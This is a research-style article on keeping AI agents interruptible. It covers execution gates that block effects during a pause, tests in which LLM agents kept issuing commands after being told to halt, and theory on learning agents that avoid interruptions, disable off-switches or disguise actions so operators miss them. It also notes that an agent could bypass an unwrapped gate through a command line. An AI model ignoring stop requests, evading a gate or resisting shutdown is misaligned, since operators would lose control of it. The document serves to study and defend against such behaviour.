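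The leak is probably rare in ordinary work because of how the models tend to behave, which can change with the next release. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and its rates may not carry over to current models. The framework failures don't depend on the model, but they do depend on the framework version, and Khan tested only particular releases. *Stop Means Stop* is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who built the remedy it recommends. Khan collected 13 public reports of related failures from users, but none describes a parallel action that went through while somebody was deciding.

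### An execution gate outside the agent

Khan argues that a framework with parallel branches has only three options when one of them needs approval. It can make the other branches wait, which gives up parallelism. It can let them run, which is the leak. Or it can require permission for every effect from a component that tracks the pause and runs on a different schedule from the branches. The first option is easy for a small agent, and the agent supplied with $\tau$-bench in effect takes it by discarding all but the first tool call in each turn.

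The third option is an execution gate. A framework could contain one, but Khan's version, SoundGate, is a separate program, so that one gate can serve several frameworks and does not have to wait for each of them to be repaired. A short wrapper around each tool submits the effect to the gate and performs it only if the gate answers "release". The submission names the run $r$, which is the piece of work that an operator could cancel, and a key $k$ that identifies the effect within that run. The gate applies the first line that fits:

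$$\text{verdict}(r,k)=\begin{cases}
\text{refuse} & \text{if run } r \text{ is on the cancelled list}\\
\text{refuse} & \text{if } (r,k) \text{ is on the released list}\\
\text{refuse} & \text{if } (r,k) \text{ is on the rejected list}\\
\text{hold} & \text{if the effect needs approval}\\
\text{release} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}$$

Suppose the maintenance agent submits its restart under the key "restart main database", and the gate holds it. If the operator approves, the gate releases the restart and adds it to the released list, so if a framework reruns the step, the gate refuses the second restart. If she rejects it, later attempts under the same key also fail. If she cancels the run, the gate discards whatever it is holding and refuses any thread that arrives afterward. Cancellation takes precedence, so a late approval can't resume a cancelled run.

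The third guarantee depends on the software reusing the same key whenever it reruns a step. If the key changes, the gate can't recognise the repeat. If two different actions share a key, the gate refuses the second one, which is annoying but safe. For example, the maintenance agent might have a good reason to restart the same database twice in one night, and the second restart would need its own key.

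A gate can hold an effect indefinitely, so Khan describes a timer that rejects the effect after a set period. This avoids the hazard of the timeout in Tallam's Pause. If the agent keeps observing while paused, an operator might do better to refuse effects than to hold them, since a held restart is an old command that could still run.

When every effect was routed through SoundGate, the live test that had leaked 215 times in 1,200 runs did not leak at all. Khan also ran 20 customer-service episodes to test whether the gate interfered with legitimate work. A program approved every change immediately, and the gate released all 20. The gate added a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds per change, in episodes that lasted more than half a minute. Saving every decision to disk, so that it survives a crash, raises the delay to roughly 10 milliseconds. Even a component this small is easy to get wrong,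 and Khan's tests caught an early version that could release the same effect twice.

All of this holds only if *every* effect passes through the gate, a condition that security engineers call complete mediation. The Python wrapper is only 22 lines long, but a developer has to find and wrap every tool that can change something, and it is easy to miss one. The maintenance agent probably has a general command line as well as a "restart database" tool. If the developer wraps only the restart tool, the agent can still bypass the gate by typing the restart command.

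The operating system can close much of this gap. Khan ran the agents' tools in an environment where the gate was the only network address they could reach, so a tool the developer forgot to wrap fails with a network error instead of succeeding unnoticed. Blocking the network doesn't prevent changes made through shared files or between programs on the same machine, which need separate restrictions. It also cuts off readings that the same tools fetch over the network, so an agent that should keep observing needs another way to get data.

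### Asking an agent to stop

Sending the agent a message to stop is much simpler than building a gate. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested how well this works on a task close to the maintenance agent's job. An LLM agent logged in to a server and ran a read-only health check of disk space, memory, load and the busiest processes. After the agent's first or second command, the experimenter notified it that the operation had been halted and told it to issue no further commands and report back.

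In half of the trials, the experimenter appended the notice to the output of the agent's command, as if the server had sent it. In the other half, the same text appeared as a message in the conversation. The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

| Channel | Mentioned the halt | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Message in the conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The agents ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was most of the remaining task. Those that received the message in the conversation typically finished the check, wrote the summary and then noted that someone had asked them to stop.

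Ignoring the notice in the command output isn't clearly a fault, because an agent that obeyed such text would be open to prompt injection. That excuse is much weaker for a message in the conversation. A milder explanation for those trials is that the agents were finishing a short, harmless job. Munirathinam concedes that the measure can't distinguish an agent that is winding down from one that is disregarding the message. The difference matters less to an operator, because one more command may be the restart.

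The result also varies widely between models. When Munirathinam repeated the test with the notice in the command output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials, while GPT-4o-mini again never stopped. These results come from small samples on one short task, in another single-author preprint, and all three models are now old. A newer model might well stop every time, but the operator would still have to test each model she uses and retest it after each update.

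Munirathinam compared this with a stop that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Code in the harness scanned each tool result for the halt notice and ended the agent's loop if it found one. On a simulated task with six models, this stopped the agent in all 120 trials with a notice and never triggered by mistake in 60 trials without one. When the same models merely received the notice, they stopped in 28 of 120 trials, and 20 of those 28 were Gemini's. The perfect score shows only that the code worked with all six models, since it ended the loop regardless of how they responded to the notice.

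For a pause in which the agent keeps watching, the same trigger should close the execution gate and leave the loop running.

International guidance on agents takes a similar position. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on research priorities and agent-safety principles that grew out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Under one of the principles, interruptibility, people must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the controls. Developers should therefore build these controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the system it runs on.

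The principle also calls for graded responses: throttling, pausing, isolating and finally terminating the agent. Whoever deploys the agent decides how serious a problem must be for each step. In the server incident, the operator might first limit the agent to one command a minute, then pause it when it proposes the restart. If it began looking for a way around the pause, she could cut its access to the database, and finally end the process. Khan's four guarantees only prevent effects, so they don't cover reversal, which the guidance assigns to whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs.

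The controls must be outside the agent's reasoning, but Khan's results show that this is not enough. The approval pauses that let actions through were all ordinary framework code, which ran outside any model's reasoning, and they failed because they covered only one branch. The execution gate should also run on a machine that the maintenance agent cannot access.

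## How pauses bias what an agent learns about its task

An execution gate stops a paused agent from acting, but the pause still becomes part of the agent's experience. An agent that learns from rewards can learn to avoid pauses, as in Riedl and Harrison's button experiment, or to cause them.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1, because its designers consider the outdoor work more important. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the robot gets no reward. Ignoring the walk to the boxes, the average reward for an outdoor job is now $\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 0=0.5$, so the robot learns to stay indoors and sort. The designers still want the outdoor work done and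 only meant the shutdowns to keep the robot dry.

An agent can also learn to seek pauses. Orseau and Armstrong mention a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. A maintenance agent rewarded for a low error rate might find that after it makes a reckless proposal, the operator pauses it, an engineer steps in and the error rate falls. It could then learn to make reckless proposals. If its weights were frozen, it could pick up this habit only through its context or notes, or if the company later trained the model on its logs. The theory below concerns agents that update their estimates after every step.

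Orseau and Armstrong's *safe interruptibility* is a property of a learning process in which past interruptions give the agent no reason to tamper with its stop controls. Putting the controls out of the agent's reach is instead meant to make tampering impossible.

### A pause as a replaced action

Orseau and Armstrong describe interruptions with a scheme that has three parts:

- The initiation function $I(h_t)$ takes the history so far and returns a number between 0 and 1. It might return 1 whenever the operator has sent the stop signal.
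- The bound $\theta_t$, also between 0 and 1, limits how often an interruption takes hold. Its actual probability is $\theta_t I(h_t)$.
- The interruption policy $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ chooses the actions during an interruption.

The agent then follows a mixture of its own policy $\pi$ and the interruption policy:

$$\mathrm{INT}^\theta(\pi)(a\mid h_t)=\theta_t I(h_t)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a\mid h_t)+\bigl(1-\theta_t I(h_t)\bigr)\,\pi(a\mid h_t)$$

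In a pause, the interruption policy does nothing, so $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(\varnothing\mid h_t)=1$. Orseau and Armstrong give stopping all motion at once as an example of an interruption policy. The execution gate is closed with probability $\theta_t I(h_t)$.

The scheme treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. The warehouse robot's record would show that it walked back inside when it rained, not that it tried to carry a box and failed.

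An agent is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it learns to act as well as possible on the assumption that nobody will ever interrupt it again. Let $V^{\pi}(h)$ be the expected future reward from following $\pi$ after history $h$, with a reward $k$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^k$ for some discount factor $\gamma<1$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy without interruptions. For every initiation function and every interruption policy, there must be a sequence $\theta_t$ rising to 1 such that, with probability 1,

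$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\bigl[V^{\pi^*}(h_t)-V^{\pi}(h_t)\bigr]=0$$

where the history $h_t$ comes from the agent *with* its interruptions. A weaker version requires only that the average gap shrink to zero.

### When avoiding interruptions pays

Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state example with $\gamma=0.5$ to show that an agent can fail this test simply by maximising its reward. In state $s_1$, action $b$ earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there. Action $a$ earns 1 and takes it to $s_2$, where $a$ again earns 1. But an interruption in $s_2$ forces the agent to take $b$, which earns 0 there.

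If nobody interrupts, always taking $a$ is worth $1+0.5+0.25+\dots=2$, and always taking $b$ is worth $0.9/(1-0.5)=1.8$. The best policy is therefore to take $a$. Now suppose that interruptions occur in $s_2$ with probability $\theta$. Even if only the first visit to $s_2$ is at risk, the value of always choosing $a$ falls to

$$1+0.5\,(1-\theta)+\frac{0.25}{1-0.5}=2-\frac{\theta}{2}$$

This is at most 1.75 when $\theta\ge 0.5$, so an agent that maximises the reward it actually receives will take $b$ forever. It avoids further interruptions by never entering $s_2$, without touching the button, but it stays 0.2 short of the best uninterrupted policy. The maintenance agent might do the same by choosing a slow workaround that the operator never pauses.

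### The term that carries the bias

Like Q-learning, the standard algorithm Sarsa keeps a table of estimated future rewards, with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$. After each step, both move the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a new target:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\bigl[r_t+\gamma N\bigr]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward and $N$ is the estimated value of what comes next. The algorithms differ only in $N$. Safe-Sarsa is Orseau and Armstrong's modification of Sarsa:

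$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Q-learning:}\quad & N=\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a')\\
\text{Sarsa:}\quad & N=Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}),\ \text{where } a_{t+1}\text{ is the action actually taken}\\
\text{Safe-Sarsa:}\quad & N=Q(s_{t+1},a'),\ \text{where } a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_{t+1})
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the table in the two-state example starts with the correct values for a world without interruptions, so in $s_2$ action $a$ is worth 2 and $b$ is worth $0+0.5\cdot 2=1$. The agent takes $a$ in $s_1$ and arrives in $s_2$, where an interruption forces it to take $b$. Q-learning's target for $a$ in $s_1$ is $1+0.5\cdot 2=2$, the same as without the interruption. Sarsa's target is $1+0.5\cdot 1=1.5$. If interruptions happen half the time, Sarsa's estimate for $a$ drifts towards 1.75, while its estimate for $b$ is still $0.9+0.5\cdot 2=1.9$, so the agent switches to $b$ in $s_1$. Safe-Sarsa draws $a'$ from the agent's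 own policy, which nearly always picks $a$ in $s_2$, so its target stays close to 2.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not. They connect this to the distinction between off-policy and on-policy learning. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn the value of the best policy while following a different one. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of the policy it follows, including any interruptions.

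*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that what an agent learns when its actions are modified depends on whether its update uses the action it would have chosen or the one that was executed, rather than on whether the algorithm is on-policy or off-policy. For example, a version of Sarsa that samples the next action from its current policy is still on-policy, yet it ends up behaving like Q-learning.

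| Method | Next action used in the update | Learned response to pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest estimate | Ignores them |
| Safe-Sarsa | One drawn from the agent's own policy | Ignores them |
| Sarsa | The one executed | May avoid states where pauses happen, or disable the switch in advance |
| Evolution strategies | None; they compare whole policies by total reward | May do the same, and may also disguise the policy so that nobody pauses it |

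Evolution strategies test many variants of a policy and favour those that collect the most reward. They can exploit any link between behaviour and pauses. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes the resulting agent as trying to obscure its policy and disable its off-switch. A maintenance agent trained this way might learn to word its restart so that the operator doesn't recognise it.

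But ignoring pauses has a drawback. Langlois and Everitt point out that an agent that ignores changes to its actions also fails to notice when it has damaged itself. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated a similar failure in a game where an agent could drink whisky for a small reward but would then move at random 90% of the time. The agent drank the whisky when it used the Q-learning update, which assumes that it will act well afterwards, but learned to walk around the flask when it used the Sarsa update.

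An agent that ignores pauses won't prepare for them. It might begin moving a database to a new server one minute before a nightly freeze. Orseau and Armstrong say that scheduled interruptions, such as a one-hour pause at 2 a.m. every night, may need a completely different solution, because people would want the agent to plan around them.

### Why the button has to fail at first

The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, and a pause button that always works can prevent that. If the operator pauses the maintenance agent every time the error rate reaches 8%, the agent never learns what a restart would do at 8%. Orseau and Armstrong therefore allow the button to fail. Their $\theta_t$ is the probability that pressing the button interrupts the agent, and it approaches 1 only gradually.

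The speed matters because the agent's exploration also declines. Let $n$ be the number of times the agent has been in a given state, $m$ the number of available actions and $\varepsilon$ the probability that the agent picks an action at random. One of their schedules sets $\varepsilon=c/\sqrt n$ and $\theta=1-c'/\sqrt n$, with constants $c$ and $c'$ above 0 and no larger than 1. Even if the operator presses the button on every visit, the agent tries any given action on visit $n$ with a probability of at least

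$$\frac1m\,\varepsilon\,(1-\theta)=\frac{c\,c'}{m\,n}$$

The sum of $1/n$ over all visits is infinite, which ensures infinitely many tries. If $\theta$ rose faster, as $1-c'/n$, the probability of trying the action would shrink like $1/n^{3/2}$. The sum of these probabilities is finite, so the agent might stop trying the action before learning its value. Even the slower schedule provides very little exploration in the worst case. With two actions and $c=c'=1$, the agent would try the action it rates lower about seven times on average in a million visits.

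With $c'=1$, the button fails with probability 1/10 on the hundredth visit to a state and 1/100 on the ten-thousandth. A smaller $c'$ makes failures rarer but slows learning. Any nonzero failure rate conflicts with the guarantee that no gated effect happens during a pause. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, regard such schedules as protection against the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step, but expect faster schedules to work in practice. If the operator sometimes leaves the agent alone in the same situation, the agent can explore during those visits.

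An engineer can also finish training the agent before interrupting it. A policy that is already optimal remains safely interruptible under any interruption scheme, because the agent has nothing left to learn from the interruptions. Riedl and Harrison saw something similar in their experiment, where an agent trained without interruptions accepted the lost reward when interruptions began.

The theorem also shows only that the bias eventually disappears, not how long that takes. It assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, which excludes irreversible mistakes such as deleting the only backup. Orseau and Armstrong prove the weaker version for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment, so great learning ability doesn't by itself rule out safe interruptibility. But no computer could run that agent, and they leave open whether policy-search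 methods can easily be made safely interruptible. These methods adjust the policy directly and include most reinforcement learning for language models.

They also assume that the designers have already specified the reward correctly, so a pause provides no information about what people want. But an operator who pauses the agent when it attempts a restart, because she thinks restarts are a bad idea, might be glad if the agent learned to avoid them.

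### Discarding the data from pauses

A simpler remedy is to delete whatever the agent experienced around an interruption. This works in the warehouse because, without the rainy trips, every outdoor job in the data gives a reward of 1, as the designers intended. But Orseau and Armstrong warn that deletion is likely to introduce its own bias, citing the example in *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short online post.

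In the example, an agent chooses between actions $a$ and $b$. Action $b$ has an average reward of 1/2. Action $a$ leads to state $s_1$, and from there to either $s_3$ or $s_4$, with an average reward of 1/3, so $b$ is the better choice. Suppose somebody interrupts the agent whenever it enters $s_3$, and the software deletes the whole episode. Of the episodes that start with $a$, only those that reach $s_4$ remain, and their average reward is 2/3. Action $a$ now looks better than $b$, so the agent takes it and runs into more interruptions. Collecting more data doesn't remove the bias.

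The warehouse avoids this problem because the rain is unrelated to the value of a delivered box, whereas the interruptions in the post's example remove the worse outcomes. An operator could easily do the same. Suppose restarts clear 60 of 100 overloads, and she pauses the agent during 30 of the 40 failures and deletes those incidents. The remaining data contain 60 successes in 70 attempts, a success rate of 86%.

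El Mhamdi and colleagues do recommend discarding some data in a setting with several agents. They imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, both still learning. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, but never when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Braking slows both cars and costs them reward, so Bob's car learns from these interruptions to follow too closely, although it is never interrupted itself. Adam can still brake but no longer dares to, even when there is snow on the road.

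Agents that use an update such as Q-learning's avoid this bias if they can see one another's actions, but not if they see only their own. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and get a reward of 1 if their choices match, and nothing otherwise. Interruptions force the second agent to choose 1. When the second agent already favours 1, the first agent's choice of 0 is rewarded with probability $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-\theta)$. The more often people interrupt the second agent, the lower the value the first learns for 0, and it can't tell that the interruptions are the cause.

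To remedy this, they tell every agent at the end of each step whether any agent was interrupted during it, and leave the interrupted steps out of the learning. They prove that this removes the influence of interruptions on each update, provided that the agents explore enough and the update rule doesn't depend on the interruptions. The proof is consistent with the post's example because their method removes less data than the example does. The step from $s_1$ to $s_3$ happened before the interruption, so it stays in the data, and the agent still learns where action $a$ can lead.

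The proof also needs the chance of an interruption to depend only on the state $s$ and the action $a$, and not on the next state $s'$ or the reward $r$. With $\Theta_t=1$ if an interruption occurs at step $t$,

$$\Pr(\Theta_t=1\mid s,a,s',r)=\Pr(\Theta_t=1\mid s,a)$$

An operator breaks this condition if she watches a restart go wrong, presses the button and has the software mark that same step as interrupted.

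In the server incident, the condition also fails because the pause changes the outcome. During the pause, "do nothing" at an 8% error rate leads to recovery because an engineer is throttling the traffic through a separate tool, whereas doing nothing without a pause may lead to more failures. A Q-learning agent that learned from both cases would overrate doing nothing, even though Q-learning is safely interruptible in Orseau and Armstrong's setting. Leaving the paused minutes out of the training data would remove this bias. If the engineer instead sent the throttle command through the agent's own interface, and the software recorded it as the executed action, those minutes would be a fair sample of what throttling does and could stay in, though learning from someone else's actions has its own problems. These recommendations follow from the conditions of the proofs, and no experiment cited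 here has tested them.

El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks as an open problem. They suspect that a network could overfit to the situations that interruptions push the agents into.

### The off-switch test and later experiments

Leike and colleagues tested the theory on two learning systems that were new in 2017. Their agent had to cross a small grid to a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step. The direct route led through a cell where, half the time, the agent got stuck until the episode ended. The agent could collect more reward by taking a detour to press a button that disabled this interruption, but the researchers wanted it to walk straight to the goal and accept the risk.

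After a million training steps, the on-policy system, A2C, pressed the button. The off-policy system, Rainbow, ignored both the button and the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's results predicted. A2C and Rainbow differ in many ways, so the comparison alone can't show which difference caused them to behave differently.

Rainbow's result also depended on a small change to its code, which made it learn from the action that was executed. When the interruption replaced the agent's move "left" with "up", Rainbow learned from "up". If it had learned from "left", it would have learned that moving left often gets an agent stuck, and pressing the button would have looked worthwhile. Developers who train an agent behind an execution gate could easily make this mistake, because the software around the agent naturally logs what the agent proposed. This would have the same effect as telling the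 agent that its blocked restart had succeeded.

This kind of mismatch may explain why Riedl and Harrison's Q-learning agent learned to disable its ordinary button. Their interruptions pushed the agent off its work cell. If the algorithm attributed that displacement to the agent's own move, the theorem didn't apply.

In *Questions on the (Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning*, Möhn describes an informal experiment in which agents balanced a pole on a moving cart and were interrupted whenever the cart went too far to the right. With interruptions, the cart's average position was further left for both algorithms, but the numbers varied widely between runs, so Möhn drew no firm conclusion. The interruptions also ended the episode instead of replacing the agent's actions, so the experiment didn't test the theorem.

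*Parenting* (2019) changes the source of the reward instead of the update. A person watches short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better ones. She would never favour a clip in which the agent dodges an interruption, and the agent loses no reward when an episode ends early, so it has nothing to gain from dodging. This works only to the extent that she can recognise dodging. More recently, *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests whether agents comply with shutdown requests inserted into their work, rather than what they have learned from earlier interruptions.

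### Agents that are neutral about shutdown

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes shaping an agent's preferences so that it has no reason to resist shutdown. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that makes up roughly the agent's whole life. Two trajectories have the same length if shutdown comes after the same number of time steps. Under Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Having no preference means choosing at random. Thornley argues that, given some further conditions, such an agent pursues its goals as if it could not affect when it will be shut down, so it gives up nothing to delay or hasten shutdown.

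Developers can train for this by lowering the reward when an agent keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Cullen and colleagues did this in grid worlds where agents could press a button to run for longer. The agents became nearly neutral about length and still collected close to the maximum reward for each length. According to *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, agents trained with this method were also less likely to give up reward to influence when they were shut down in environments they had not seen.

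A pause can leave the time of shutdown unchanged, however. Suppose an agent wants only paperclips, as in Thornley's example of an agent with bad goals, and makes one per time step until the operator shuts it down after 100 steps. If the operator pauses it for 20 of those steps, it makes 80 paperclips instead of 100. Both trajectories are 100 steps long, so POST permits the agent to prefer the one without the pause. An agent with that preference would give up as many as 19 paperclips to disable the pause button. POST alone therefore doesn't prevent the agent from resisting such a pause. This is an inference from POST's definition. Thornley doesn't draw it, and states only the narrower aim that agents shouldn't resist shutdown.

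The inference depends on what counts as a time step. An agent that keeps observing during a pause still runs its loop and proposes actions, so it continues to accumulate steps. A frozen agent takes no steps. If the operator shuts it down at a fixed clock time, a freeze could shorten its life from 100 steps to 80, and POST would then make it neutral between being frozen and not. POST would therefore offer more protection for a full freeze than for a pause with continued observation.

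Designers could try to extend the condition. Thornley mentions a suggestion by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that similar rules could apply wherever people want an agent to have preferences within a context but none between contexts. If the number of paused steps defined the context, the paperclip agent could prefer one trajectory with 20 paused steps to another, but it would have no preference between 20 paused steps and none, so it would have no reason to give anything up to disable the pause button. The grid-world experiments measured neutrality about running time, so they provide little evidence that training would produce neutrality about the number of paused steps.

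## What an agent can learn without acting

While the maintenance agent watches the error rate fall from 8% to 1%, it can only do passive learning, which means learning from data it did not influence. After enough incidents, it could probably predict how fast errors fall once an engineer throttles traffic, and guess when she will do it. But predicting what happens after she throttles traffic is different from knowing what the agent's own throttle command would cause.

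Suppose the engineer can see how many connections the database has open and the agent can't. She throttles mostly when the count indicates an overload, which is also when throttling works. In the agent's records, recovery often follows throttling, partly because throttling clears overloads and partly because she mostly throttles when there is one. A hidden factor that influences both the choice and the outcome is called a confounder. If the agent throttled at every 8% reading, its recovery rate would be lower than the one in its records.

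### Seeing an action and doing it

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A learner watches many rounds and sees which box the expert opens and what is inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

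Let $\Theta$ be the number of the box with the prize and $A$ the number of the box that someone opens. For a spectator,

$$P(\Theta=1\mid A=1)=\frac{1\cdot\tfrac12}{1\cdot\tfrac12+0\cdot\tfrac12}=1$$

When the expert reaches for box 1, the learner is right to expect a prize there. When the learner has to play alone, its model of the expert favours neither box, so it picks one at random. If it then updates on its own choice as it would on the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in whichever box it picked. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

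The correct calculation uses the do-operator, a notation from causal inference for an action that someone sets from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. The learner chose without knowing $\Theta$, so its choice carries no information about $\Theta$:

$$P(\Theta=1\mid do(A=1))=P(\Theta=1)=\tfrac12$$

Its chance of a prize is the average over both arrangements:

$$P(\text{prize}\mid do(A=1))=\sum_{\theta}P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,A=1)\,P(\theta)=1\cdot\tfrac12+0\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12$$

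The argument also holds for experts who make mistakes, so it applies to the server incident. Suppose an error rate of 8% leaves an overload and a database fault equally likely. The engineer, who can see the connection count, throttles with probability 0.9 in an overload and 0.2 in a fault. An agent that sees her throttle should conclude

$$P(\text{overload}\mid\text{throttle})=\frac{0.9\cdot0.5}{0.9\cdot0.5+0.2\cdot0.5}\approx0.82$$

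If the agent had chosen to throttle, the figure would have stayed at 0.5. Her inaction is also informative, because when she leaves the traffic alone, the probability of an overload falls to $0.05/0.45$, or about 0.11.

The same gap appears in the success rate. Suppose throttling clears 90% of overloads and 10% of faults. Throttling then works in about 75% of the incidents where the engineer uses it, because most of those are overloads. An agent that throttled at every 8% reading would succeed $0.5\cdot0.9+0.5\cdot0.1=50\%$ of the time. More records of her work would make the 75% estimate more precise but would not move it towards 50%.

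Ortega and colleagues also simulated an agent that had to choose among five levers. The best lever paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The agent didn't know which lever was best, but it imitated an expert who pulled that lever with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. In three runs of 20 pulls, the agent treated its own past pulls as the expert's and got stuck on a wrong lever twice. In three more runs, it treated them as interventions and found the best lever every time.

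The six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic behind them is general. When an agent sees the expert pull a lever, the odds that this lever is the best, relative to any other lever, are multiplied by $0.6/0.1=6$. If the pull loses, those odds are divided by 3. An agent that mistakes its own pulls for the expert's therefore doubles its odds on a lever each time it pulls that lever and loses.

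How much this matters depends on what the agent can't see. If the maintenance agent could read the connection count too, it would learn nothing new about the cause from the engineer's choice, and it would reach the same answer by observing as by acting.

### Three marks for the log

A throttle command in a log may be one that the agent executed, one that somebody else executed, or one that the agent only proposed while the execution gate was closed. Each calls for a different update. With the figures above, an agent that finds a throttle command followed by a recovery should reason as follows:

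| Origin of the command | Does the choice say anything about the cause? | Does the recovery show what throttling does? | Probability of an overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed by the agent | No | Yes | 0.90 |
| Executed by the engineer | Yes | Yes | 0.98 |
| Only proposed | No | No, because nobody throttled | 0.50, if a recovery without throttling is equally likely in both cases |

Software that logs every action must therefore mark which of the three each one was. Suppose the agent proposes to throttle, the gate blocks the command, and the engineer meanwhile repairs a faulty disk. If the log lists the throttle as executed, the agent will assign a 90% probability to an overload that never occurred.

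Mistaking proposals for the engineer's commands is worse, because the agent can repeat its proposals every minute. If it treats each one as a new decision by someone who can see the connection count, its estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.82, then 0.95, then 0.99, even though it has received no new information.

The label "executed by another" is still coarse, because what the agent can infer from a choice depends on what the other party knew. A fallback rule that reacts only to the error rate adds no evidence of an overload. Ideally the log would also give the reason for each action. A note such as "throttling because all connections are in use" records the confounder where the agent can read it.

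An agent that learns statistically needs more data if its history marks who took each action. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating an action that a model observes and the same action when the model performs it as two entirely different symbols. For a sequence of three yes-or-no events, that raises the number of possible histories from 8 to 64. A language model that reads a label in plain English may well need much less data, because it already knows what "executed by the engineer" means, but this assumes that it uses the label well, which is a guess.

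Marking the log doesn't solve every problem of training on someone else's decisions. As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the agent act and then having the expert reveal what she would have done at that point. The training penalises the agent for giving her choice a low probability, while its own action stays in the history as an intervention. This can't be done while the gate is closed, because the agent's action never happens and the expert never faces its consequences. The agent has only recordings of the expert at work. Training an agent to adapt from such recordings alone, when the expert may have known something that wasn't recorded, was in general an open problem in 2021.

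### Two learners on one stream of data

Passive learning can go badly because of neural networks rather than hidden causes, even when the marks are correct and the learner sees everything the actor sees. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) demonstrated this in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a design named after a tandem bicycle, on which both riders travel the same route but only the front one steers. They took the idea from a 1963 experiment in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled the movement developed adequate vision.

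In the software version, two agents learned to play Atari games with Double DQN, a form of Q-learning that replaces the table of estimated rewards with a neural network. The active agent played and stored its experience, while the passive agent played only in tests. Both had the same architecture and trained on the same batches of this experience in the same order. Apart from their random starting weights, the main difference was that only the active agent influenced the data.

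Across 57 games, the passive agents generally failed to learn adequately from data that was good enough for their active partners. The active and passive networks gave similar values to the actions the active agent usually took, but their estimates for other actions were less similar. After 100 million steps, they rated different actions highest in more than 75% of the situations the active agent encountered, averaged over the games. In about 12 games, the passive network also greatly overestimated the values of some actions, and these errors grew as training continued.

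This happens because the network can misjudge actions that rarely appear in the data. If the maintenance agent used such a network and watched an engineer who almost always throttles at 8%, each incident would correct the network's value for throttling. The value for restarting depends on many of the same weights, so it would shift too, and nothing in the data would correct it. If it rose above the value for throttling, an agent that could act would restart the database, see the bad result and correct the estimate, but a passive agent would keep the error until somebody let it act.

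Several variations of the experiment support this account. When the active agent made more random moves, the data included more of the actions it would normally avoid, and the passive agent did better relative to it. Randomness in the game itself, which produced no new choices, made no substantial difference. Training the passive network more often on the same data made it worse. Q-learning builds its targets partly from its own estimates, so errors could have compounded, but giving the passive network the active network's targets closed only a small part of the performance gap. When the two agents shared every layer except the last, the passive agent played as well as the active one.

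### The forked tandem

The ordinary tandem experiment compares two agents that both start untrained. A paused agent is usually already competent, so the forked version of the experiment is closer to its situation. Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent for part of its normal schedule and then copied it. One copy stopped learning but kept playing, and the other trained on the resulting data without playing. Both copies had the same weights at the fork, so the data came from the same policy that the learning copy started with.

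The learner's performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games, even though it only had to stay as good as it already was. Pong, one of the exceptions, has only three actions, and in many situations the choice among them has no lasting effect.

A frozen policy produces almost no data about the actions it avoids, and the learning copy's estimates for them drifted until some of those actions looked best. Performance collapsed just as badly when the learner used Sarsa, which estimates the value of the existing policy, instead of Q-learning, which assumes the best next action. Ostrovski and colleagues found much the same when the learner fitted the rewards that had followed each move. In each case the network became accurate about the actions in the data, but its errors about other actions ruined its play.

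Another variant of the experiment froze the store of experience instead of the policy. The learner then trained on its own last million steps, which came from several recent versions of itself. Its skill declined more slowly but still collapsed. The learner therefore needed fresh results from its current policy to expose its current mistakes, even though it had generated the old data itself.

The gap between the two agents shrank substantially when the second agent could also play and took 10% to 20% of its training data from its own games. When half the data came from its own games, the gap disappeared. A paused agent can't collect such data from the real system, though it could collect some from a test copy.

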